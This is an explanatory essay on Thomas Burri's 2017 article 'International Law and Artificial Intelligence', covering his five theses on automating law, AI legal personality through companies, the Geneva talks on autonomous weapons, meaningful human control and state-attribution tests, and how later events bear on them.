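# Thomas Burri's "International Law and Artificial Intelligence" (2017)

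## The article, its author and the law it starts from

Thomas Burri's *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is an eighteen-page article about what artificial intelligence means for the law between states. Burri teaches international and European law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, and the article fills pages 91 to 108 of volume 60 of the German Yearbook of International Law. In the abstract Burri proposes five arguments, on automation, personhood, weapons systems, control and standardisation. Each has a short section, and each section's heading already states the conclusion. In plain words:

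1. Automation will not take over international law (from page 92).
2. AI entities with legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, are emerging, and the law will need review as they do (page 95).
3. The "Geneva process" will end in a ban on autonomous weapons systems, but only on those that operate beyond meaningful human control (page 98). The process is a series of talks among states under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. The weapons are ones that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.
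4. Existing international law offers useful insights into what control over AI means and how far people may delegate decisions to it (page 101).
5. "Supersoft law" will govern AI (page 105). The label is Burri's own. It corresponds to "standardisation" in the abstract's list, which suggests norms even further from binding law than the declarations and guidelines that lawyers call soft law.

Burri took a position on five points, in roughly two to four pages each, rather than writing the survey that the article's broad title suggests. Three of the positions are outright forecasts, about automation, the weapons talks and the norms that will govern AI. On legal personality, he predicted that such entities will emerge and advised a review of the law. Only the argument on control is mainly about law as it already stood in 2017. Events since then can support or refute the forecasts, while the claim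 about control depends on how well the comparison with older rules works.

The rules of state responsibility determine when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. They are not one of the five headings, but they bear on the argument about control because a state is often responsible for what others do only if it controlled them.

According to the abstract, the arguments together are meant to show "where international law needs to be adapted" to cope with what Burri calls a revolution under way, and "the inspiration that may be drawn from existing international law" for governing AI. The personality argument mostly serves the first aim and the control argument the second. Other international lawyers soon framed the field similarly. Deeks (2020), in *Introduction to the Symposium*, opened a collection of essays by asking how AI will affect the substance of international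 law and how international law may guide states' decisions to deploy AI.

The publisher's open page has the article's abstract and headings but not the text beneath them. The account below therefore attributes to the 2017 article only what the abstract and headings contain. Any fuller reasoning comes from Burri's other writings, cited where used.

### Publication and setting

The article is dated 27 October 2017 in St. Gallen's repository. On 2 November, Burri gave a lecture of about half an hour under the same title, *International law and artificial intelligence* (2017), at the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law in Cambridge. On 22 December a blog notice, *Burri: International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), announced the working paper as forthcoming in the yearbook. The abstract in that notice ends after the list of five aspects and lacks the sentences about the two aims,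 which appear in the published version.

The printed volume came out later. It is the volume for 2017, but the publisher dates it 2018, and another notice, *New Volume* (2019), reported on 22 January 2019 that it was out. Duncker & Humblot's author page, *Burri, Thomas*, gives 25 February 2021 as the date of first online publication. For scoring, the forecasts are best treated as views from late 2017, though Burri may have revised the text before it went to print.

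The Walther Schücking Institute at Kiel University edits the yearbook, which has appeared since 1948. The editors put Burri's article in a group of seven called "International Law and the Dehumanisation of Activities" (*German Yearbook of International Law*, 2018). "Dehumanisation" here means that people drop out of activities they used to carry out themselves. In the other six articles, Helmut Philipp Aust wrote on human rights law and algorithmic authority, Aldo Chircop on automated merchant ships, Stephan Hobe and Benjamyn Scott on civil aviation, Stefan Kaiser on automated and autonomous systems in general, Nicholas Tsagourias and Russell Buchan on automatic cyber defence, and Antje von Ungern-Sternberg on artificial agents and general principles of law.

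Burri covers AI as a whole in eighteen pages, so his arguments had to be compact. Chircop's neighbouring article spends some thirty pages on ships alone, covering the duties of flag states, coastal states and port states. Burri has no heading on responsibility, but Kaiser has a part on "Responsibility, Control, and Attribution", and von Ungern-Sternberg has one on responsibility without human fault. Elsewhere in the volume, Anja Seibert-Fohr examines when states incur responsibility for their involvement in serious wrongdoing by others.

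### Burri's work on robots and AI

Burri came to AI through work on robots. According to RegHorizon's profile *Thomas Burri*, he began working on the law and ethics of robots and AI in 2012, attended the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2015 and had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2016. The Robotics Challenge was a contest run by the US defence department's research agency in which robots attempted disaster-response tasks. Burri also published "The Politics of Robot Autonomy" (2016) in a journal of risk regulation. By the time of the yearbook article, he had worked on the subject for five years, partly among engineers.

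Burri also helped to write the kind of norms he predicted would spread. The IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers, published a first version of its charter *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and a first full edition in 2019. In a note to *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (Burri 2022), he disclosed that he had co-written the charter's section on law, which deals with trust in autonomous systems and with their legal status. This work showed him closely how such documents are made. Readers may also want to discount his forecast about supersoft law a little because he helped to make such norms, though possibly not until after 2017.

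His later work stays close to two of the five arguments. The University of St. Gallen's page *Associate Professor Burri* describes a project, funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, that uses experiments to study meaningful human control of AI. A 2023 paper from the project compares how well people predict the behaviour of an AI system and of another human in the same task. That year he also launched a competition in which about a dozen international teams assessed companies' AI applications against the European Union's upcoming AI Act. Outside AI, he and Jamie Trinidad edited a book on the International Court of Justice and decolonisation, a subject that is useful for understanding soft law.

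### Reception

In 2025 the publisher's page listed only eight works citing the article, based on a count by the citation registry Crossref. Their subjects include the training of comparative lawyers, AI as a subject of crime, digital diplomacy, the coordination of international organisations and, in a Turkish-language work, the future of international law. Judging by that list, no school of thought has formed around any one of the article's five theses.

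Two of the eight show where the article fits. *Legal and human rights issues of AI* (Rodrigues, 2020) covers many problems, from opaque algorithms and discrimination to liability for damage, and includes legal personhood, the topic it most clearly shares with Burri's article. It is also the most cited of the eight, with 109 citations on the same count. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (Maas, 2021) separates approaches that start from a particular AI application from those that start from a field of law and examine how AI affects it. Maas finds both important but too often isolated from each other, and urges policymakers to add a third perspective that looks at how AI changes social practice. Burri's article draws on both of the older approaches, since it covers autonomous weapons, which are an application, as well as the legal concepts of personality and control.

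The Crossref count is surely too low, because much of the citing in this subject happens in law-review footnotes. *Does Digitalization Change International Law Structurally* (2023), an article in the German Law Journal, is missing from the list of eight, but its first footnote cites Burri's article as an example of general scholarship on digitalisation and international law, without discussing his theses.

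### How international law comes about

Burri's 2022 chapter describes what it calls the conventional picture, in which international law comes from treaties that states conclude and customs that they observe. States agree on the law at the top, and it then trickles down into their national legal orders. Burri argued that AI norms had taken another route, but a phrase like "supersoft law" makes sense by contrast with the conventional picture.

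A treaty is a written agreement negotiated between states, and it binds only those that formally consent to it, usually by ratifying it. The CCW is an example, and a ban on autonomous weapons would most naturally take this form. Treaties can be precise, but they take a long time to make. Deeks observed in 2020 that states had been slow to make new agreements for AI or to amend old ones.

Customary law does not have to be written down. It arises only when states consistently act in a certain way because they accept that the law requires it. Governments everywhere roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, but this is not custom because none of them thinks the law requires it. The president's immunity from arrest by the host country, however, is a matter of law, and governments treat it as one. Custom is hard to establish for new technology because there is little practice at first, and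 states tend to keep their practice secret when the technology is military.

Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and principles that guide conduct but are not legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, issued a typical example in May 2019, a recommendation that set out five abstract principles for AI.

Burri notes that soft norms can help to interpret binding rules that would otherwise stay ambiguous, and that some acquire an authority close to that of binding law. His example is the International Court of Justice's 2019 advisory opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius during decolonisation. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but two years later a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, hearing a boundary dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives, treated the court's findings as having legal effect.

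None of this law was about AI in particular when Burri wrote. Even in 2021, the primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) reported that no international laws focused specifically on AI or automated decision-making. General rules still applied. The primer cites the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Bill of Human Rights, among other instruments, and rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. A public authority that lets software decide who receives a benefit, for example, still has a duty not to discriminate. But human rights treaties mainly bind states, and private companies build most AI systems, so the treaties affect those companies mainly through what states require of them.

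### Responsibility and personality

Under the rules of state responsibility, a state must stop conduct and make good the harm if the conduct counts as the state's own (lawyers call this attribution) and breaches an obligation that bound the state at the time.

Attribution is easy for soldiers, police officers and ministries, because a state acts through its organs and is responsible for their conduct even when they exceed their orders. It is harder for private persons, whose conduct normally counts as the state's only in special circumstances, for instance if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. If an army fires a weapon that picks its own target, there is a strong case for attributing the attack to the state, however the weapon selected the target, because the army is an organ of the state. If a private firm runs the system from abroad, with loose encouragement from a government,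 attribution depends on what the government controlled and how much control it had.

In the 2022 chapter, Burri describes control as "central to responsibility of all types", which includes state responsibility, and lists it among the notions that international lawyers should reassess in the light of AI. They were slow to do so. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin still found state responsibility "relatively underexplored", even though allocating responsibility is one of the main legal problems that AI raises.

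An entity needs legal personality before it can bear legal responsibility. Lawyers use "person" more broadly than other people do. A state is a person in international law in the fullest sense, since it can conclude treaties, bring claims against other states and owe reparation. A company gets its personality from national law, typically by registration. It can then own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and the company owes its debts, not its shareholders. It has much less personality in international law, although investment treaties, for example, let some companies bring claims against states. A human being has legal personality without registering, holds human rights against states, and can face trial for international crimes such as genocide.

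So legal personality can vary in extent, and an entity needs neither a body nor a mind to have it. A shipping company, for example, is a legal person but is not conscious. This makes the idea of a legal person with an AI system at its centre less strange than it first sounds. The keywords on the St. Gallen record include "Corporate Law" and "Companies" alongside "Personhood", which suggests that Burri expected to find such a person in company law.

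## Whether international law can be automated and AI can be a legal person

Burri's first heading is "International Law Will Not Be Automated". Automation could mean that AI helps a government's lawyers find cases and summarise documents, that it drafts treaties or works out from a mass of state practice whether a custom exists, or that it decides disputes between states in place of judges. Burri most likely meant that machines would not take over making international law or deciding cases under it, because the heading refers to the law rather than to lawyers' tools. It would also have been odd in 2017 to deny that lawyers would use AI at all, since Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016), in *Can Robots Write Treaties?*, had already used neural networks to draft investment treaties.

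### Automating the law

The strongest argument for Burri's forecast is that international law depends on the consent of states. A treaty written by a program binds nobody until states agree to it. A program can count how many states follow a practice, but the practice becomes custom only if states also accept it as law. An international court can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. Better AI therefore does not automate international law unless governments choose to hand over these decisions. The argument's weakness is that a government can do so without announcing it. If a ministry signs whatever its drafting system proposes, the system's proposals determine the content of the law even though the ministry formally makes it.

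Automation looks most tempting for customary international law. In principle, a court should examine the practice and legal views of almost 200 states. The lawyer Stefan Talmon, whom van den Hoven (2022) quotes in *Making the Legal World*, thinks it practically impossible for the International Court of Justice to examine them all. The court has to be selective, and it may choose the practice that supports a rule it already has in mind.

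In 2019, Tamar Megiddo proposed reducing this bias with larger and more representative datasets. Machine learning might even identify possible customary rules that nobody had considered, which human researchers would then check. One early project of this kind mapped how states reacted to the US strikes on Syria in April 2018, in order to work out their legal positions on the use of force. Megiddo conceded that smaller, poorer and non-English-speaking states would remain underrepresented.

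Wolfgang Alschner, who is hopeful about these methods, pointed out that researchers must also work consistently across languages and decide which official statements show that a state accepts a rule as law. Newer language models probably ease the language problem, but someone still has to define acceptance before a program can count it. Van den Hoven worries that such tools could undermine accepted legal practice without anyone noticing. That could happen if courts began to treat a tool's output as the custom itself rather than as evidence of it.

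An experiment has now tested how AI drafts legal texts, though it concerned constitutions, not treaties. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models write constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary, who debated in five phases and voted on clauses. Ricaud and Galushko used six families of models and varied whether an adversarial character called the Hegemon took part and whether humans had access to the AI community's world. The 40 sessions produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

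The drafts shared about six core themes, and all 40 ruled out "digital slavery". Ricaud and Galushko measured each clause's novelty by how far its wording was from human constitutions and existing law on digital rights. Most clauses adapted a familiar legal idea to software. One, for example, gave every AI an encrypted memory space that it alone controlled, which is close to the privacy of the home. The models did worse where there was no clear human analogy. Several drafts mentioned self-modification but treated it like human learning, without working out how it would differ. The researchers concluded that such assemblies can assist human lawmakers but cannot replace them.

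This is indirect evidence about treaties. One model played every character, so no delegation had its own interests, and bargaining over interests is a large part of treaty-making. The six model families tested also left out Anthropic's models and OpenAI's flagship ones, so the best systems might do better. Mostly recombining old ideas does not necessarily make a drafter bad either, since Ricaud and Galushko note that human lawmakers usually borrow from other legal systems. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) also found commercial models limited at drafting law, although it described the contracts and other private-law documents produced by specially trained models as impressive. If AI drafting improves, Burri's forecast will depend even more on consent and less on what AI can do.

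Letting AI decide disputes would be a bigger step. Under the principle of consent, two states could agree to accept a model's ruling, much as they now agree to arbitration, but no states are known to have done so. States would want to know how easily a clever advocate could sway the model, which is the subject of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026).

Matthijs Maas made nearly the same forecast as Burri but was much less reassuring about the law's future. *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019) distinguishes three effects AI could have on international law. States could patch the law to deal with new situations ("development"), automated systems could take over from it ("displacement"), or AI could erode it ("destruction"). Maas thought displacement unlikely. He thought states could in principle deal with many of the problems by patching the law,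 but he expected AI to damage important areas of it in practice, because the gaps would be hard to patch and because AI would give powerful states capabilities that weaken their reasons to take part in legal regimes or comply with them.

Burri's heading could therefore be right even if international law declines, because it is a prediction about who will make and apply the law, not about whether powerful states will keep obeying it. In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, Maas (2021) later described the further possibility that technical control over behaviour could replace legal rules altogether. For instance, if exported machines could not carry out a forbidden act, states would have less need for a treaty against it, and international law would have a smaller role even though nobody had automated it.

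### A company run by a program

Burri's second argument is that AI entities with legal personality are emerging and that the law must be reviewed as they do. His other writing of the time describes how an AI could gain legal personality through a company. *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* summarises a paper he wrote with the American scholar Shawn Bayern and four others. That paper builds on Bayern's idea about the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of company whose owners are called members. An LLC's operating agreement sets out how the company acts, and Bayern noticed that the agreement can adopt a machine's outputs as the company's acts.

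Suppose a programmer in New York has written a program that licenses photographs.

1. She sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company accepts a contract whenever the program outputs an acceptance, and makes whatever payments the program orders.
3. She leaves the company. It now has no members, but the program keeps running, and the agreement still turns its outputs into the company's acts.

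The company, not the program, is the legal person, but no human being decides what the company does. Burri and his co-authors call the company a "housing" for the AI system.

The last step is the doubtful one, because under company law a company normally has members. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the uniform act that serves as a model for American states lets an LLC continue without members for 90 days. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period fixed in the operating agreement, so the programmer could try to set a period of several centuries. The paper also argues that a legislature that wanted to forbid companies without members would have ordered them to dissolve after the 90 days. This argument is weak, because the 90-day allowance can just as naturally be read as a deadline.

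Most of the techniques in the joint paper, which also covers German, Swiss and UK law, rely on rules that lawmakers wrote for transitional phases of a company, such as winding up. Burri himself asked whether an entrepreneur should be allowed to prolong such a phase just to preserve an AI system's legal personality. He also worried that such a company might claim constitutional rights.

Burri also raises a concern that applies to companies with human members. The managers could find an AI system so useful that they become complacent and follow it in everything. The programmers might then be the only people with real influence over the company, and company law has few rules about programmers. This problem is arguably likelier than a company without members, since it can arise in an ordinary firm without any legal trick.

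### Free movement in the European Union

Burri (2017), in *Free Movement of Algorithms*, argued that if one member state of the European Union accepted a company housing an AI system, the others would have to accept it too, even if they did not want it. France, for example, would have to treat such a company formed under German law as a legal person. The EU's founding treaties guarantee freedom of establishment, which allows a company formed in one member state to set up in another. Burri relied on three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Daily Mail* (1988), the court treated companies as creations of national law, which leaves it to the home state to decide whether a company exists. In *Centros* (1999), it held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company, even though the owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish capital requirements. In *Überseering*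 (2002), it required Germany to recognise a Dutch company's capacity to sue in German courts.

Member states may restrict the freedom of establishment only for good reasons and only as far as necessary. Burri gives one such reason in his summary of *Free Movement of Algorithms*. If no human controls the company, a state may be unable to fully enforce its law, particularly its criminal law. The state may then require the company to name a responsible natural person, for example on its letterhead or in a register, so that there is somebody to prosecute. But Burri thought that refusing to recognise the company's legal personality would violate the freedom of establishment, be unsuitable for enforcing the law, and go further than enforcement requires.

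The result is fairly moderate, since AI companies could cross borders freely but a state could require a human to answer for a company that nobody controlled. The result leaves open how much control that person would need. A named person who cannot stop the program would mostly take the blame and do little to prevent harm, and punishing them for acts they could not prevent would also be unfair.

The argument also depends on finding a member state whose law permits such a company. Of the four legal systems in the joint paper, only the German one can now provide access to the internal market, because the United States and Switzerland were never in the EU and the United Kingdom has since left. For a company formed elsewhere, Burri thought it unclear how far countries would tolerate new uses of foreign company forms.

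Burri was sceptical of electronic personhood, the special legal status for some robots that a European Parliament report proposed in May 2016. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and Burri thought they had not given it the power to create a new kind of person. Even if they had, the necessary consensus might be hard to reach. He took Bayern's company mechanism more seriously, though it got less attention, because it needed neither a new EU law nor agreement among governments.

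### Objections

The best-known objection to AI personality concerns accountability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use a legal person made of software to shield themselves from liability. A victim might win a case against it and find that it had no money, and it would be hard to punish meaningfully. Grant was also one of Burri's co-authors on the company paper, but that paper showed what existing law might permit and did not recommend it.

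One reply is that legal personality can make AI easier to hold to account. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, argue in a Fortune commentary (2026) that a legal identity gives a court a definite target for responsibility and damages. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal person treated as one actor even though its parts keep changing. This would help where many copies of a model work together and a victim cannot tell which one caused the harm. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that the law has often given personality to things without consciousness when that was useful.

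A definite target for legal claims is not much help if it has no money. Lawmakers could require each AI company to hold a minimum amount of capital, but Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank doubts that this would work. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner can therefore split a business into many entities with little money in each. Many of them may also run on the same model, so that one defect causes harm across all of them at once. The developer is best placed to prevent this but, under current rules, pays for only a small part of the damage. If Zucca is right, the reply does not answer the objection. Naming a responsible human does not fully answer it either, because that person can go to prison but can rarely compensate thousands of victims.

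Other critics challenged Bayern's mechanism directly. In 2018, Matthew Scherer disputed that American LLC law allows it. Lynn LoPucki raised nearly the opposite objection that year, fearing, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), that company law would let algorithms operate beyond the effective reach of regulators. LoPucki's warning matters only if something like Bayern's mechanism works, so the two critics cannot both be fully right. Doubts about whether current law allows the mechanism have some official support. Government Technology reported Patibanda-Sanchez's view that AI probably could not be used to start an LLC, because the process has various "human touches" built in. But Bayern's founder is human, so this view does not settle what happens after she leaves.

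### What legislatures and courts have decided

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no AI system had legal personhood anywhere by November 2026. The nearest thing is the legal recognition of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run largely on software rules. Wyoming has let them register as LLCs since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a law in 2022 that allows them to be legal persons. Both places recognise the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it.

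Several American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five more states in June. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, counted at least four states with a prohibition by November. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that a Kentucky legislator is proposing a law that would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill gave a similar reason, so the accountability objection has had a political effect.

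Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for review if the science of AI consciousness changes. This is a fair objection to laws such as the Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems "nonsentient" as well as deny them personhood. But consciousness has little to do with Burri's kind of AI person, which is a company. It is also unclear whether the bans would apply to a company run by a program, since its lawyer could argue that the company is the legal person and that nobody is asking the state to recognise the AI.

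Courts have said less about AI personhood. In patent cases brought by Stephen Thaler, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 held that an AI system could not be an inventor. Both courts were interpreting patent statutes, and neither decided whether a legislature could make an AI system a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

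Delaware has come closest to what Burri predicted. A draft bill of June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" within a supervised testing programme. An AI agent would run the company's daily business. The Next Web, in *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, explains that the company could own and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name, all at the agent's direction. Unlike Bayern's company, it would keep one member. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, adds that a contract would bind the company only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. However, the member may be another company, so the company might still have no human as its direct member, although Burri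 wanted one on the letterhead.

The plan has met resistance. In October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). It was still a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn described how it would work in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Hoel and Aguirre regard machine-only corporations as a slippery slope towards AI rights that would leave humans with less power. They want AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons. Burri thought EU law would allow measures such as a register, but would not let a member state make human control a condition of recognising the company.

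### National and international personality

All of these laws concern personality under national law. Even the Marshall Islands, a sovereign state, gives a DAO the status of a company, not of a subject of international law. An AI system could hold rights and duties directly under international law only if states established them by treaty or custom.

But legal personality under national law can bring rights under international law. Freedom of establishment comes from a treaty between states and benefits any company validly created under a member state's law. Investment treaties allow some companies to bring claims against states, and many protect companies formed under one party's law when they invest in the other. On the face of it, a company run by a program could qualify, although the states that signed the treaty never considered the possibility. If a state wants to keep such companies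 from suing it, the review Burri calls for would have to cover its treaties as well as its company law, and the state cannot change those treaties alone.

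## Whether autonomous weapons will be banned and what counts as control

Under his third heading, Burri forecasts that the Geneva talks will end in a ban on autonomous weapons and that the ban will cover only weapons "operating beyond meaningful human control". The two forecasts need separate scores, because the talks could fail to produce a ban even if states eventually make a treaty with that scope.

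### The convention and the talks in 2017

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, covering dangers including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States can add more protocols, so it was an obvious place to discuss a new kind of weapon. In Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a former UN disarmament chief recalls that sixteen countries supported discussing autonomous weapons there.

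The convention has 128 member states, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. A state that dislikes a proposed ban could decline to ratify it, but the consensus rule also lets it stop the others from adopting the ban under the convention.

States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group first met in November 2017, a few weeks after the date on Burri's article. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported in its *CCW Report* that delegates disagreed even about which weapons they were discussing. Some wanted to cover only future weapons, and others wanted to include existing systems with some autonomy.

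Predicting a ban was still reasonable at the time. In 1995 the convention's members had banned blinding lasers before armies came to rely on them, and the talks on autonomous weapons had moved from informal meetings to a formal group in under three years. A narrow ban also looked easy to accept, since few governments would say openly that they wanted weapons beyond human control.

### A phrase that everyone could accept

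The British organisation Article 36 put "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Filling the Empty Box* that the group argued that international law requires such control over individual attacks. The phrase then spread among people who otherwise disagreed about autonomous weapons.

The term "meaningful human control" may have spread partly because it can mean so many things. An operator might approve every strike, supervise the weapon with the ability to stop it, or choose an area and a time limit and then leave it alone. A government could call any of these meaningful. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five purposes for which people call for human control, and argues that they must state the purpose before they can decide how to organise the control. For example, a quick veto may be enough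 to prevent accidents but may not be enough to respect the dignity of the person under attack.

Burri was sceptical of the phrase. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) lists several works that doubt it, and cites Burri's article for the view that it is "devoid of substance". So he expected states to set the limits of the ban with a phrase he considered empty. This makes sense as a political forecast, because states can agree on an empty phrase without giving much up. But such a ban would be weak, since each government could decide that its own weapons were under meaningful control.

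### A broad ban, a narrow ban or the existing law

Supporters of a broad ban want to prohibit any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. *Banning autonomous weapons* argues that these weapons are inherently unlawful and unethical under existing standards. It disputes the common objections that machines could follow the laws of war more closely than soldiers do and that the weapons are inevitable whatever the law says. A broad ban would also be easier to apply, because it is simpler to determine whether a person chose the target than whether somebody had enough control.

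Armies already use autonomous weapons, and some of the uses are fairly easy to defend, which makes a ban difficult. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes these uses in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The targets are military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, and a human often supervises. A navy would be reluctant to give up a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. The ICRC also warns that armies are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target.

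A narrower treaty would ban the worst autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch (2021) called for a ban on those that target people and a requirement to keep the others under meaningful human control. This would leave missile defence lawful. The proposal goes further than the ban Burri predicted, because it would forbid a weapon that targets people even if a human had meaningful control over it.

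According to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*, the new law that most people have in mind is a duty to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapons. Sauer thinks the two approaches differ, even if one might call them closely related. The difference matters little for scoring Burri's forecast, however, because a law that requires meaningful human control over every weapon also forbids weapons without it.

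Other lawyers think that existing law is enough. The ICRC blog's *Autonomous control is human control* argues that a human still decides to launch the attack, because whoever switches on an autonomous weapon knows that it may attack. That decision may be as specific as choosing a single target, or more like setting a policy that software carries out, but the rules on the use of weapons apply either way. A great advantage of relying on existing law is that much of it already binds Russia and the United States, whether or not they sign anything new.

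Maya Brehm gives the best reply in the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where she warns that old rules can formally survive while their meaning changes radically. For example, the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If armies come to treat a software check as all that is feasible, the rule will protect people less, even with its wording unchanged. Brehm wanted an explicit duty of human control and thought the expert group was well placed to write it.

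### What Geneva decided

Asia Times reports that the expert group has usually met twice a year since 2017. In 2019 states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. The group then worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The 2025 version would have prohibited weapons that armies cannot use in line with the laws of war and limited the targets, duration and area of operation of the others. It referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is even more flexible than "meaningful human control".

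The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide the future of this work. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not agreed on. On Friday afternoon, a new version offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law. During the night, this was weakened to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

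At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft text still called on states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the prohibitions had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding.

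Burri's first forecast has therefore not come true so far. It had no deadline, so a ban in 2028 or later could still prove him right, but this looks unlikely. The states that blocked negotiations in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028. They would probably also give up more by accepting a ban now, since armies use weapons that were mostly hypothetical when the talks began.

His second forecast has proved more accurate. The 2025 draft was narrow, as is the kind of treaty Sauer describes. Burri seems to have been right that states would not agree on a broad ban in Geneva. But he apparently overestimated how much the major military powers would accept, since Russia would not accept even a reference to unspecified prohibitions.

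### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions and led to consultations in New York the following year. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a third by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it.

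These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch suggested both routes for autonomous weapons in 2021, and Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem must now look beyond the CCW.

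Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty made this way, and other states with the most advanced weapons might also stay out. The treaty could still restrain its members and stigmatize the weapons, as the mine ban did to some extent even among states that never joined. But it would not fulfil Burri's forecast, because he expected the ban to come from the Geneva process.

### Two tests of control

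In his fourth argument, Burri turns from what states will agree on to what can be learned from existing law about control over AI and the limits of delegation. He names no specific rules in the abstract. In their 2023 paper, Christen and colleagues point to the tests for attributing conduct to a state and cite the two main cases, which partly conflict.

In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them and helped choose their targets. The court held that this support was not enough to make the United States responsible without "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

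In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the Bosnian Serb forces had fought on behalf of the Yugoslav state, which affected what law applied to the war. It used a test called "overall control", which is looser than the International Court of Justice's. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it pays and equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military activity, even if it did not order any particular act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility and kept its own.

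A hypothetical case shows how the tests differ. An army gives forty autonomous drones to a militia across the border. The army pays and trains the militia, helps plan its campaign, and writes the target profile, the description that the drones use to recognise rocket launchers. The militia picks a valley and sends the drones over it for six hours. A drone mistakes a lorry carrying drainage pipes for a launcher and kills the driver.

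Neither test would be necessary if the army, an organ of the state, had launched the drones instead of the militia. The state had overall control but probably lacked effective control, since the militia chose the time and place. The International Court of Justice uses the effective control test, under which the killing would probably not count as the state's act.

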